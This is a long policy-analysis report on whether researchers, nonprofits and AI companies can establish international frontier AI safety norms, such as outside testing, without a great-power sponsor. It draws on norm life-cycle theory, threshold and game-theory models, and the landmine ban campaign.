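# Can Non-State Actors Set International Safety Norms for Frontier AI Without a Great-Power Sponsor?

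## What a norm is, and what a great-power sponsor adds

International safety norms for frontier AI are shared standards for how frontier developers and the governments that oversee them ought to behave. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Under typical norms, a developer should test a new model for dangerous capabilities, publish its plan for dealing with them, and report serious incidents. Researchers, nonprofits, campaigners and the developers themselves have helped write most of these standards. It is an open question how far they can get without the support of either the United States or China, the two great powers in this field. The question matters now because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither government has led a binding international regime to govern them.

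### Norms, laws, standards and promises

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given ...". The paper distinguishes norms from other rules by their quality of "oughtness". People who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it earn praise, or no reaction once everyone takes the norm for granted.

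The norm of outside testing, for example, is the shared judgment that a developer does something wrong if it releases a new model to the public without first letting independent experts examine it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expressed this judgment when he said that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports the remark in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules.

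A law on the same subject does not require shared judgment. Illinois legislators made outside assessment compulsory in S.B. 315, so even a developer who thinks it pointless must comply. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes the duty as an annual independent compliance audit from 2028, which differs somewhat from a test before each release. Legislators in California and New York considered a compulsory version but dropped it, and developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside assessor.

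A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. On 9 November 2026, ten AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security (distinct from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace). According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. A promise also covers only those who make it. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so nobody can accuse them of breaking it. If outside testing is a norm, people can still criticize them for neglecting it.

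Technical standards specify how to do something, such as which dangers to test for, how much access testers get, and how they report their results. An engineer can follow a standard exactly without having a view on whether testing is right. The Paris signatories agreed to collect the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository and publish them in standardised formats, and designing those formats is a job for standards writers.

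To tell whether a norm exists, as distinct from the laws and promises around it, Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. American officials revealed that they recognised an emerging norm against land mines when they explained why they felt compelled to keep them in South Korea. Without such a norm, they would have had nothing to explain. Similar evidence has begun to appear for outside testing of AI. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already judged safe or they cannot find adequate experts. Drafters have no reason to write such exceptions for a practice that companies may freely skip. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, describes growing support for independent assessment among policymakers,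 industry leaders and advocates. The norm appears to exist, but it looks weak, because the compulsory version was dropped in California and New York amid industry opposition.

### Who writes norms, and with what

A non-state actor is any body that is neither a government nor made up of governments. Many kinds of bodies fit this definition, and they bring different assets.

Scientists bring expertise. Humanitarian and campaigning groups rely more on moral standing. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, helped found what became the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Professional bodies can shape their members' daily practice. Accounting associations from ten countries, for example, set up the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules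 for company accounts later spread around the world. Standards organisations have procedures that help rival firms agree on a text, and industry associations can bring one position to many firms at once.

Companies can draw on their market position. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) point out that frontier developers are closest to where the risks begin, while large purchasers, investors and insurers can write safety criteria into their contracts and checks. Their evidence, from a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, shows much more about what such firms could feasibly do than about whether they will do it.

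AI companies are targets of these norms because they build and release the models. They are also authors because, as CSIS explains, only a handful of firms have the computing resources and technical expertise to work at the frontier, so regulators in every jurisdiction hear from largely the same ones. Anthropic wrote its transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

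Campaigners for AI safety norms can lobby developers directly, an advantage that older campaigns mostly lacked. A developer can adopt outside testing without waiting for any parliament. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms for states, and they mention only in passing an exception that the scholar Paul Wapner had noticed, in which environmental activists lobbied McDonald's directly about its clamshell sandwich boxes.

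The drawback is that the companies bound by the rule also write it. Of the nine frameworks in the CSIS comparison, the two least demanding were Anthropic's proposal and the Seoul commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in May 2024. Anthropic's was the only one without measures to protect a model from theft. CSIS attributes the light demands to companies wanting room for decisions that suit their own products, not to bad faith. Still, the most demanding American state bills failed, and those that became law mirrored what the industry already did. A norm that asks developers to do only what they already do is easy to establish but changes little. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the CDT also warns of capture, where the regulated come to control the regulator, and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established firms from newcomers.

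### What a sponsor supplies

In this report, a sponsor is a government that backs a norm with one or more of five things: convening power, money, legal force, inducements and penalties. Non-state actors can find substitutes for some of these.

Convening power is the ability to bring people to a meeting. President Macron's meeting in November 2026 drew about fifty participants, including several heads of government, the US Treasury secretary and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio also attended, but he probably could not have brought that group together himself.

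A great power's money is easier to replace than its other contributions. Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* reports that by 2012 the Gates Foundation gave more to the World Health Organization than any member state except the United States. Nearly all of it went to projects the foundation had chosen. This funding also reduced trust, and developing countries then led a push for rules on how the organisation deals with private bodies.

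Private actors have no substitute for legal force. The accounting standards mattered as much as they did because more than a hundred countries had adopted them by 2010.

Private purchasers and insurers can offer inducements, but governments can offer larger ones, and can use them against a norm as well as for it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective.

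Campaigners can shame a company and customers can leave it, but the US government can impose much heavier penalties. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on the use of its AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules". On 12 June the government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

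Daugirdas concludes from cases like these that private actors take part in global governance only when states let them, and that states can change their minds. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) similarly argues that many kinds of participants attend AI diplomacy, but states still decide what goes on the agenda and into the non-binding texts. Both arguments are strongest for norms that need a place in a treaty or an international organisation. They apply less obviously to a practice that five or six companies could adopt quickly, although the Pentagon's action shows that a government can also intervene in a company's own terms of use.

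### Degrees of sponsorship

Most real cases have partial sponsorship, so a five-step scale describes them better than a simple division into sponsored and unsponsored. Outside testing is again the example.

| Step | What governments do | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| No state support | Nothing, or they object | A developer hires an evaluator under a private contract |
| Toleration | A great power lets the effort proceed and may attend, but signs nothing | The US Treasury secretary goes to the Paris meeting; Washington does not sign the Call |
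| Middle-power support | States other than the two great powers convene, sign or pay | France hosts the meeting, and six states sign |
| Great-power endorsement | Washington or Beijing backs the practice without compelling it | A US order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
| Great-power mandate | Washington or Beijing makes the practice a legal duty | Bills in Congress would do this; none had become law by late November 2026 |

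The steps rank norms by who backs them, not by their force. Illinois and the European Union can both bind developers by law, yet neither is a great power in the sense used here. The Illinois audit rule even goes against the wishes of a federal administration that wants to pre-empt state AI laws.

Norms also move along the scale. The accounting standards began with professional associations, and one country after another gave them legal force. Critics then objected that everyone on the board had a commercial interest, and the organisation ended up under a monitoring body that states control. Norms can also move in the other direction, because a government can revoke its endorsement. The Pentagon at first tolerated Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, but later stopped doing so.

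Whether a norm has a sponsor is a matter of degree, and the answer can change within a year. Even a private contract may have a government behind it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between the Trump administration and six technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that California had sued the company that same week. Signatories of the Accord have also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

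### What makes a non-state actor credible

A body that cannot compel anyone needs credibility to have influence. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that networks of campaigners can rarely coerce powerful states and must persuade them. Four things make persuasion easier.

The first is competence, which is scarce enough in AI testing that the EU code allows for developers who cannot find a suitable expert. Independence of funding is harder to judge. OpenAI's evaluators will work with its source code, training data and unreleased models. They need that access to do the job well, but OpenAI controls it. Goodfire's "primary audience" will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Policymakers in Washington have not settled who should license auditors or who should pay them. Advocates can also share funders. CSIS found that many of the same civil society groups worked on both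 the EU code and the American state bills, some with money from the same philanthropic sources.

A record of accuracy takes years to build, and outsiders can check it only if evaluators publish. The public repository promised in Paris would help, since readers could compare an evaluator's predictions about a model with what the model later did.

The last element is standing with parties who distrust one another, and this is where the AI field is weakest. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists ten companies among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and none is a Chinese developer. CSIS found voices from the Global South conspicuously absent from the making of frontier AI rules. Daugirdas shows why that absence matters. Developing countries complained in the early 2000s that some nongovernmental organisations, especially Northern ones, had a stronger voice at the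 IMF and World Bank than many small states did, and authoritarian governments tend to see civil society groups as a channel for their domestic opponents. Beijing has been more welcoming to companies, and in 2018 it passed laws to encourage Chinese firms to join international standards bodies. China may therefore listen to a technical committee when it would not listen to a campaign.

### Three tests

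A norm's success can be judged separately by whether it was established, whether it spread beyond its authors, and whether people kept to it when doing so was against their interests.

A signed text does not establish a norm by itself. It is better evidence of a norm if developers who depart from the practice feel obliged to explain why, and people who did not help write the norm find their reasons inadequate. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately distinguish whether a norm exists from whether behaviour changes, so a norm can pass this test even if some of those it applies to break it.

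To show that a norm has spread, one needs adopters who had no part in drafting it. Counting similar laws is not enough, because the same few people may have influenced the wording in both Brussels and Sacramento. Bengio supported a California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of another EU working group and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. The adopters who count most are critical actors, those without whom the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to a ban on them, but Google is plainly critical to outside testing of AI. Google did not join the Paris Call, but Google DeepMind has adopted a form of outside testing in which the tester is a great power, by agreeing to evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,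 a US government body.

The third test needs a case where compliance hurt the company, such as a delayed release, a lost contract, or an embarrassing report that it let stand. A clean evaluation is weak evidence because the company didn't have to give anything up. Bogen makes a related point, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", so the test depends on what a developer does after an evaluator finds a problem. The norm's step on the scale at the time also matters. A company that holds to outside testing under a White House pact and a state lawsuit has kept the norm, but the evaluators and campaigners who first argued for it can claim only part of the credit.

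## How norms spread from a few adopters to many

The best-known account of how norms spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, which explains how states adopt norms from one another. They illustrated it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. In frontier AI, however, the adopters who matter most are about ten competing companies. A threshold model from sociology and a simple game-theory model help explain when adoption among them would continue or stop.

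### The norm life cycle

The life cycle has three stages, emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between emergence and cascade.

Norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that propose a norm and try to persuade others to adopt it, dominate the emergence stage. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain most entrepreneurs' motives without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself, because campaigners may gain nothing from success and may be punished for campaigning. Suffragettes, for example, broke windows, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike.

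Norm entrepreneurs rely heavily on word choice to persuade people. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support under that name because it linked the practice to male circumcision, which people often value. They won more support after they renamed the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women, which tied it to human rights norms that people already accepted. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, while others work within an organisation that has other purposes, and those purposes affect which norms they can promote. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

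In the cascade stage, governments that have adopted a norm, along with international organisations and campaign networks, press other governments to follow. They use praise and censure, backed by material incentives and sanctions. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Governments at this stage may adopt a norm for reasons that have little to do with its merits. They want other countries to regard them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens pay attention to foreign opinion. They also want to fit in with the states they compare themselves to, and their leaders want others to think well of them.

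By the internalisation stage, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it. Professional training is a major cause of this. It teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to do, and they bring those values into the government offices that hire them.

Women's suffrage went through all three stages. Campaigners took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in twenty countries. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted women's suffrage before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure. The first adopters, New Zealand, Australia and Finland, were not great powers, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

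Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. They call this a tentative hypothesis and add that nobody had yet explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. One of their cases is women's suffrage, which twenty states, about a third of the total, had adopted by 1930. Another is the landmine ban, which about a third of states backed in May 1997, shortly before support surged. Researchers identified 1930 as the tipping point for suffrage after seeing how it later spread, so the one-third figure is of limited use to a campaigner who wants to know whether a norm is about to spread.

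Whether a norm spreads also depends on which states adopt it. The first Geneva Convention would not have spread across Europe without France and Britain. Other states matter because of their moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. But not every critical state has to adopt a norm for it to spread. The landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

A norm's content probably also affects whether it spreads. Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to that harm is short. This might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign organised by many of the same people never reached a tipping point. Norms about testing AI models fit this description poorly, because the chain from a skipped test to an injured person is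 usually long.

### Pressure from abroad

Campaigners sometimes seek support abroad before they have persuaded anyone in power at home. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink (1998) studied activist networks that cross national borders and named one common pattern the boomerang. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the steps. When their own government blocks a policy change, local activists ask international nongovernmental organisations for help. Those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on whoever is blocking the change.

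An American group that makes no progress in Congress could use the boomerang tactic by taking its case to Brussels. The EU can make rules for any developer that sells in Europe, so it can put pressure on an American company even if Washington does not act. The tactic is less promising when the target is the American or Chinese government itself. It works only if foreign governments have something the target needs, such as trade, money or approval, and few have such leverage over a great power. Activists in China would also take a personal risk by inviting foreign pressure.

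*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns in which international groups, blocked at the international level, turn to local activists for support. In the ordinary boomerang, local activists ask international groups for help, which makes those groups somewhat accountable to the people they speak for. Campaigns that international groups start lack that request, which raises a question about their legitimacy. AI safety groups would face the same question if they sought partners in countries that have so far had little say in frontier AI rules.

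### Ten companies instead of 190 states

There is no good reason to expect a fraction observed among states to hold among only ten companies. A third of ten companies is three or four, and each company's decision changes the share of adopters by ten percentage points. One state more or less makes little difference when a third means about 63 of 190 states.

Most of the ten companies are also critical actors. If nine developers test their models and the tenth releases a dangerous one without testing, the public is still exposed to it, so a norm for frontier AI needs closer to unanimous adoption than the landmine ban did. Women's suffrage didn't have this problem, because women in New Zealand could vote whether or not women in Britain could.

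Companies don't need the consent of citizens, as states do, but the opinions of their customers, employees, investors and regulators matter to them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the people who run, fund and work for AI companies often care about the effects of their products. Esteem can therefore influence an executive much as it influences a head of state. The three still model companies as if they wanted only profit, as a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

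Because companies need no parliament to adopt a practice, they can also drop it quickly.

The most important difference is competition. Giving women the vote did not make a country fall behind its neighbours, but a developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose its lead, and with it customers, data and scarce researchers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. If the advantage is small, developers have less reason to cut corners on safety. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

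### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled how far a behaviour will spread when each person's choice depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining them exceed the costs, at which point that person acts too. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of innovations.

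Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to let outside evaluators test their models before release. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other developers that must adopt the practice before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with threshold 0 adopts first, which leads the developer with threshold 1 to adopt, then the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

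Suppose only the developer with a threshold of 1 changes, and its threshold rises to 2. The developer with a threshold of 0 still adopts, but every other developer is waiting for at least two others to adopt first. Adoption stops at one company, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

In general, the share that has acted by the next step equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current share. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less. The process ends when r stops changing.

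His main lesson was that an outcome is a poor guide to what people want. Eight of the nine companies that didn't adopt outside testing in the second group have the same thresholds as they had in the first group, where everyone adopted, but an observer would probably conclude that all nine reject it. An observer could also overestimate support. If ten companies sign a declaration, one of them may believe in it while the other nine sign because others did.

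A nonprofit can restart adoption in the second group by lowering one company's costs. For example, it might supply the evaluation team for free, so that a developer with threshold 2 becomes willing to act after one other has. All ten then adopt. But the nonprofit has to pick the right company, because the same effort spent bringing the most reluctant developer's threshold down from 9 to 5 would not restart adoption.

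A sponsor with legal force needs less information than a nonprofit. If a government compels any one of the nine holdouts to adopt, there are two adopters, which is enough for any company waiting for two, and the rest follow. The sponsor's advantage grows when the remaining companies are waiting for more adopters. Suppose that after the first adopter, nobody will move until five have. A nonprofit would have to persuade four companies one at a time, whereas one law could cover all four.

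| Situation | Thresholds | Companies that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Threshold 1 rises to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Nonprofit then lowers one 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Nonprofit instead lowers the 9 to 5 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 |
| Government instead compels the company with threshold 9 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, and one compelled | 10 |
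| Wide gap, no intervention | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

Adoption can also reverse. Granovetter's simplest model does not let people leave, but he describes a "reverse bandwagon" in which some departures cause others. If all ten developers in the first group have adopted and a government forces the one with threshold 3 to stop, the developer with threshold 9 has only eight other adopters, so it leaves. The developer with threshold 8 then has only seven, so it leaves too. This continues until only the developers with thresholds 0, 1 and 2 remain, so hostile action against a single developer can remove seven of a norm's ten adopters.

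Real developers give some rivals more weight than others, which can change their decisions. In Granovetter's example, 48 of 100 people in a crowd have joined a riot, and a person with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out. If that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the perceived share rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. A developer that pays most attention to its closest competitor may likewise adopt after that competitor alone does, or hold out after eight others have.

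The example with thresholds from 0 to 9 is unusually fragile, because each adoption depends on exactly one other. Granovetter found that if crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than half will produce one rioter or none. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the results less sensitive to gaps between thresholds. In the stalled group, adoption would resume if a company took up outside testing for an unrelated reason, such as a new chief executive's personal conviction. Developers don't publish their thresholds, so campaigners have to guess where the gaps are.

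### An experiment on tipping points

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small committed group can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and every group soon settled on a single name.

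The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of players, an average of 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In two groups of the same size, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

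This experiment is better evidence for tipping points than the history of suffrage, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority and could compare similar groups. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. In their model, the fewer past rounds people remember, the smaller the minority needed. Earlier researchers had proposed thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent.

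The setting also differed from the AI industry in ways that made change easier. The players had no stake in which name won, so they lost nothing by switching once others had switched. A developer, by contrast, pays for outside testing even if all its rivals do too. The confederates had instructions to persist, while a company that persists alone has to explain the cost to its investors. Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary materials that any player could meet any other and that no player had more power than the rest.

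The result therefore applies best to norms where everyone gains by doing the same thing. One example is the standardised formats for evaluation results that companies promised in the Paris Call, since a developer probably cares less about which format it uses than about using the same one as everyone else. Three determined developers might well settle which format everyone uses. The experiment gives much less reason to think that three developers could get the others to delay their releases.

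### When keeping a norm pays

Askell and colleagues analyse costly norms with a game in which each of two developers either complies, by maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, or defects, by cutting that spending to move faster. In the usual notation, a developer receives R if both comply, T if it defects while its rival complies, S if it complies alone, and P if neither complies. The numbers below are illustrative.

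| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Developer defects | T = 3 | P = 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival complies. Complying is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, complying is at least as good as defecting when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, p must be at least 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. Both developers do best when both comply, but each needs to be fairly sure the other will comply before it does so itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each developer will comply if it trusts the other to, so a nonprofit can make compliance more likely by giving each one good information about the other's conduct.

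The problem becomes much harder if a developer does best by breaking the norm while its rival keeps it. If T is 5 and the other payoffs are unchanged, complying is worth 4p and defecting is worth 2 + 3p, which is higher for every possible value of p. Even a developer certain that its rival will comply will defect, so trust alone cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma in a single round.

A penalty for defecting can make compliance the better choice. Suppose a developer that defects has a one-in-two chance of being caught and fined 3, which is an expected penalty of 1.5. The penalty applies whatever the rival does, so T falls from 5 to 3.5 and P from 2 to 0.5. The developer should now comply if p is at least one-half. In this example, the required p is 2 minus the expected penalty, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the expected penalty rises from 1 to 2. An expected penalty below 1 doesn't change the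 developer's choice. If the chance of detection fell to one in four, for example, the expected penalty would be 0.75 and the developer would defect again. Inspectors' ability to find breaches therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

The required p also depends on when the penalty applies. If a developer is penalized only for breaking the norm while its rival complies, perhaps because the public forgives a practice that everyone follows, the penalty reduces T but not P, and the required p rises from one-half to four-fifths.

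Governments can change the payoffs by imposing penalties, but buyers can change them too. They can refuse unsafe models or pay less for them, which lowers the payoffs for defecting (T and P), and they can pay more for safe ones, which raises the payoffs for cooperating (R and S). Finnemore and Sikkink describe norm entrepreneurs as people who calculate carefully how to change what others want. An executive who would be ashamed to break a safety promise has a lower T even without a law. But shame may not be enough when a lead over rivals is worth billions of dollars.

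The condition becomes stricter with more than two companies. Suppose a developer is better off complying only if all nine of its rivals comply, and each rival decides independently. To be two-thirds sure that all nine will comply, the developer must be about 96 per cent sure of each. With the penalty, it must still be about 93 per cent sure of each.

With the original payoffs, complying is worthwhile for a developer only if at least two-thirds of its rivals comply. Each of ten developers would therefore wait for six others, and nobody would go first, even though all of them would be better off if everyone complied. A joint promise that takes effect only when enough companies have signed would solve this, just as many treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. In the prisoner's dilemma, complying is never worthwhile, however many others do. A large enough penalty for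 not complying would make it worthwhile once a certain number of others comply.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is simpler than the situation it describes. Companies can comply to different degrees or defect without meaning to, and they may disagree about whether one of them has kept its word. They also interact repeatedly. A developer that expects its rivals to retaliate next year has less to gain from defecting today, so repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. This is a reason for optimism, but only if later rounds matter. Askell and colleagues note that if AI advances very rapidly, development may resemble a game that companies play only once.

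### Objections to the life cycle

Critics of the life cycle say it is too linear because it implies that norms move in one direction, from emergence to internalisation, and keep the same meaning along the way. Finnemore and Sikkink said that many norms never reach a tipping point, but they wrote much less about what happens when an accepted norm comes under attack.

In *Norm(ative) Change in International Relations*, the German scholar Antje Wiener looks for change in what people do and how they argue about a norm, as well as in whether they follow it. On this view, people keep deciding what a norm means after they adopt it. For example, a count of adopters would miss the disagreement between two developers who both accept outside testing, if one takes it to mean a month of full access and the other a few days with a finished product.

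Deitelhoff et al. (2013) observe that researchers studied how norms spread in the 1990s and later turned to how they erode. They classify disputes over norms, using the whaling ban and the "responsibility to protect" people from atrocities as examples. Their work suggests that dispute alone is poor evidence that a norm is declining, because the kind of dispute matters.

Some scholars argue that norms can die. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, classed the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare as dead or dying. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six cases to study when a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits it. They found that challengers contest a norm by not complying with it when the norm is not part of a system of international negotiation. Most AI safety norms are not part of such a system,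 so a company that objects to one is more likely to stop complying than to ask for an amendment.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that these diagnoses are wrong. They re-examined the norms on mercenaries, submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war, and found that each had been modified or replaced, or had become obsolete. They mainly object to using compliance to measure a norm's health. Compliance rises and falls, and a norm can survive much non-compliance because it belongs to a larger structure of related norms. A norm that seems to be declining may also reappear later in a modified form.

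This reply is persuasive for old norms but less so for new ones. A large body of law and moral belief supports the prohibition on torture, while the norm of outside testing for AI is only a few years old and has little such support. Percy and Sandholtz also count a norm as dead only when it no longer exists in any form. By that definition, a testing norm could survive even after companies had written in so many exceptions that it no longer protected anyone.

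Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of this debate, reports that scholars often reach competing conclusions because some judge a norm's strength by its legal status, others by how far people comply with it, and others by how widely people agree on it. If a company deletes its promise of outside testing but keeps hiring the evaluators, for example, the norm has weakened for a scholar who looks at commitments but not for one who looks at conduct.

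Another objection is that the life cycle focuses on the people who promote norms and neglects those who resist them, whom the political scientist Alan Bloomfield calls "norm antipreneurs". Finnemore and Sikkink partly anticipated this when they wrote that new norms always have to compete with existing ones. But an account that treats resistance as a background condition will miss opponents who raise money, form coalitions and lobby, as the AI industry did against compulsory outside assessment in California and New York.

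In the threshold model, this opposition is most effective early. In the example of ten developers, an opponent who raises one developer's threshold from 1 to 2 prevents nine developers from adopting, while one who waits and raises a threshold from 8 to 9 prevents only two.

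## Earlier campaigns that went ahead without the great powers

Since the 1990s, smaller states and campaigners have several times written international rules that the most powerful states refused to accept. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower (2017) examines whether such rules change behaviour, and broadly concludes that these treaties can succeed. His main example is the ban on antipersonnel landmines, which has come under much more strain since he wrote.

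### Bower's argument

Bower is more interested in social power, the capacity to shape how others think about the world, than in the armies and economies that scholars of international relations usually measure. A treaty can give smaller states some of this social power. Bower's earlier article, *Norms without the great powers* (2015), explains that a treaty belongs to a wider social system with legal and non-legal elements, so it puts pressure on outsiders as well as members. The United States was the only NATO member outside the landmine ban in November 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). American commanders who wanted to lay mines in a joint operation would have had to work beside allies who could not legally help.

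Bower measures the landmine ban's influence by how states behaved. Many scholars expect states to keep a treaty only when a leading state enforces it, so he checked whether the ban's members changed their behaviour without a great power behind it. Many also expect great powers to avoid new institutions they dislike, so he checked whether states outside the ban moved towards rules they had rejected. In 2015 he reported both kinds of change, with the United States among the outsiders that moved towards the rules. His later article *Entrapping Gulliver* covers the American case.

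This measure is imperfect because a state may give up a weapon for reasons unrelated to the treaty. American restraint is evidence of the treaty's influence only if the United States would have used more mines without it. The best clues are the timing of a decision and the reasons officials gave for it.

E-International Relations' *Review* of the book connects it to the choice negotiators face between strong rules that some states will refuse and weaker rules with enough concessions to bring everyone in. Bower's doctoral dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*, examines the landmine ban and the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The great powers rejected both treaties.

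The United States, Russia and China have never joined the International Criminal Court, but great powers have used it against others while resisting investigations of themselves and their allies. In 2005 the United States let the UN Security Council refer atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 all three countries voted to refer Libya. The United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025 over investigations of Americans and Israelis.

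### The landmine campaign

Six nongovernmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They already worked in mined countries and could describe the injuries first-hand. They asked for a complete ban, which was much easier to explain than the existing rules on where and how armies could lay mines.

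Governments were then discussing mines under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. They decided by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban, and in May 1996 the talks ended with tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a ban before the end of 1997. Austrian diplomats drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo.

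The organisers chose procedures that kept the great powers from weakening the treaty. Only governments that accepted the goal of a total ban could participate fully, and delegates in Oslo could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The Clinton administration asked for an exception for South Korea and a right to withdraw in wartime, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China did not sign either. Egypt and Iran still complain that the negotiations took place outside the United Nations.

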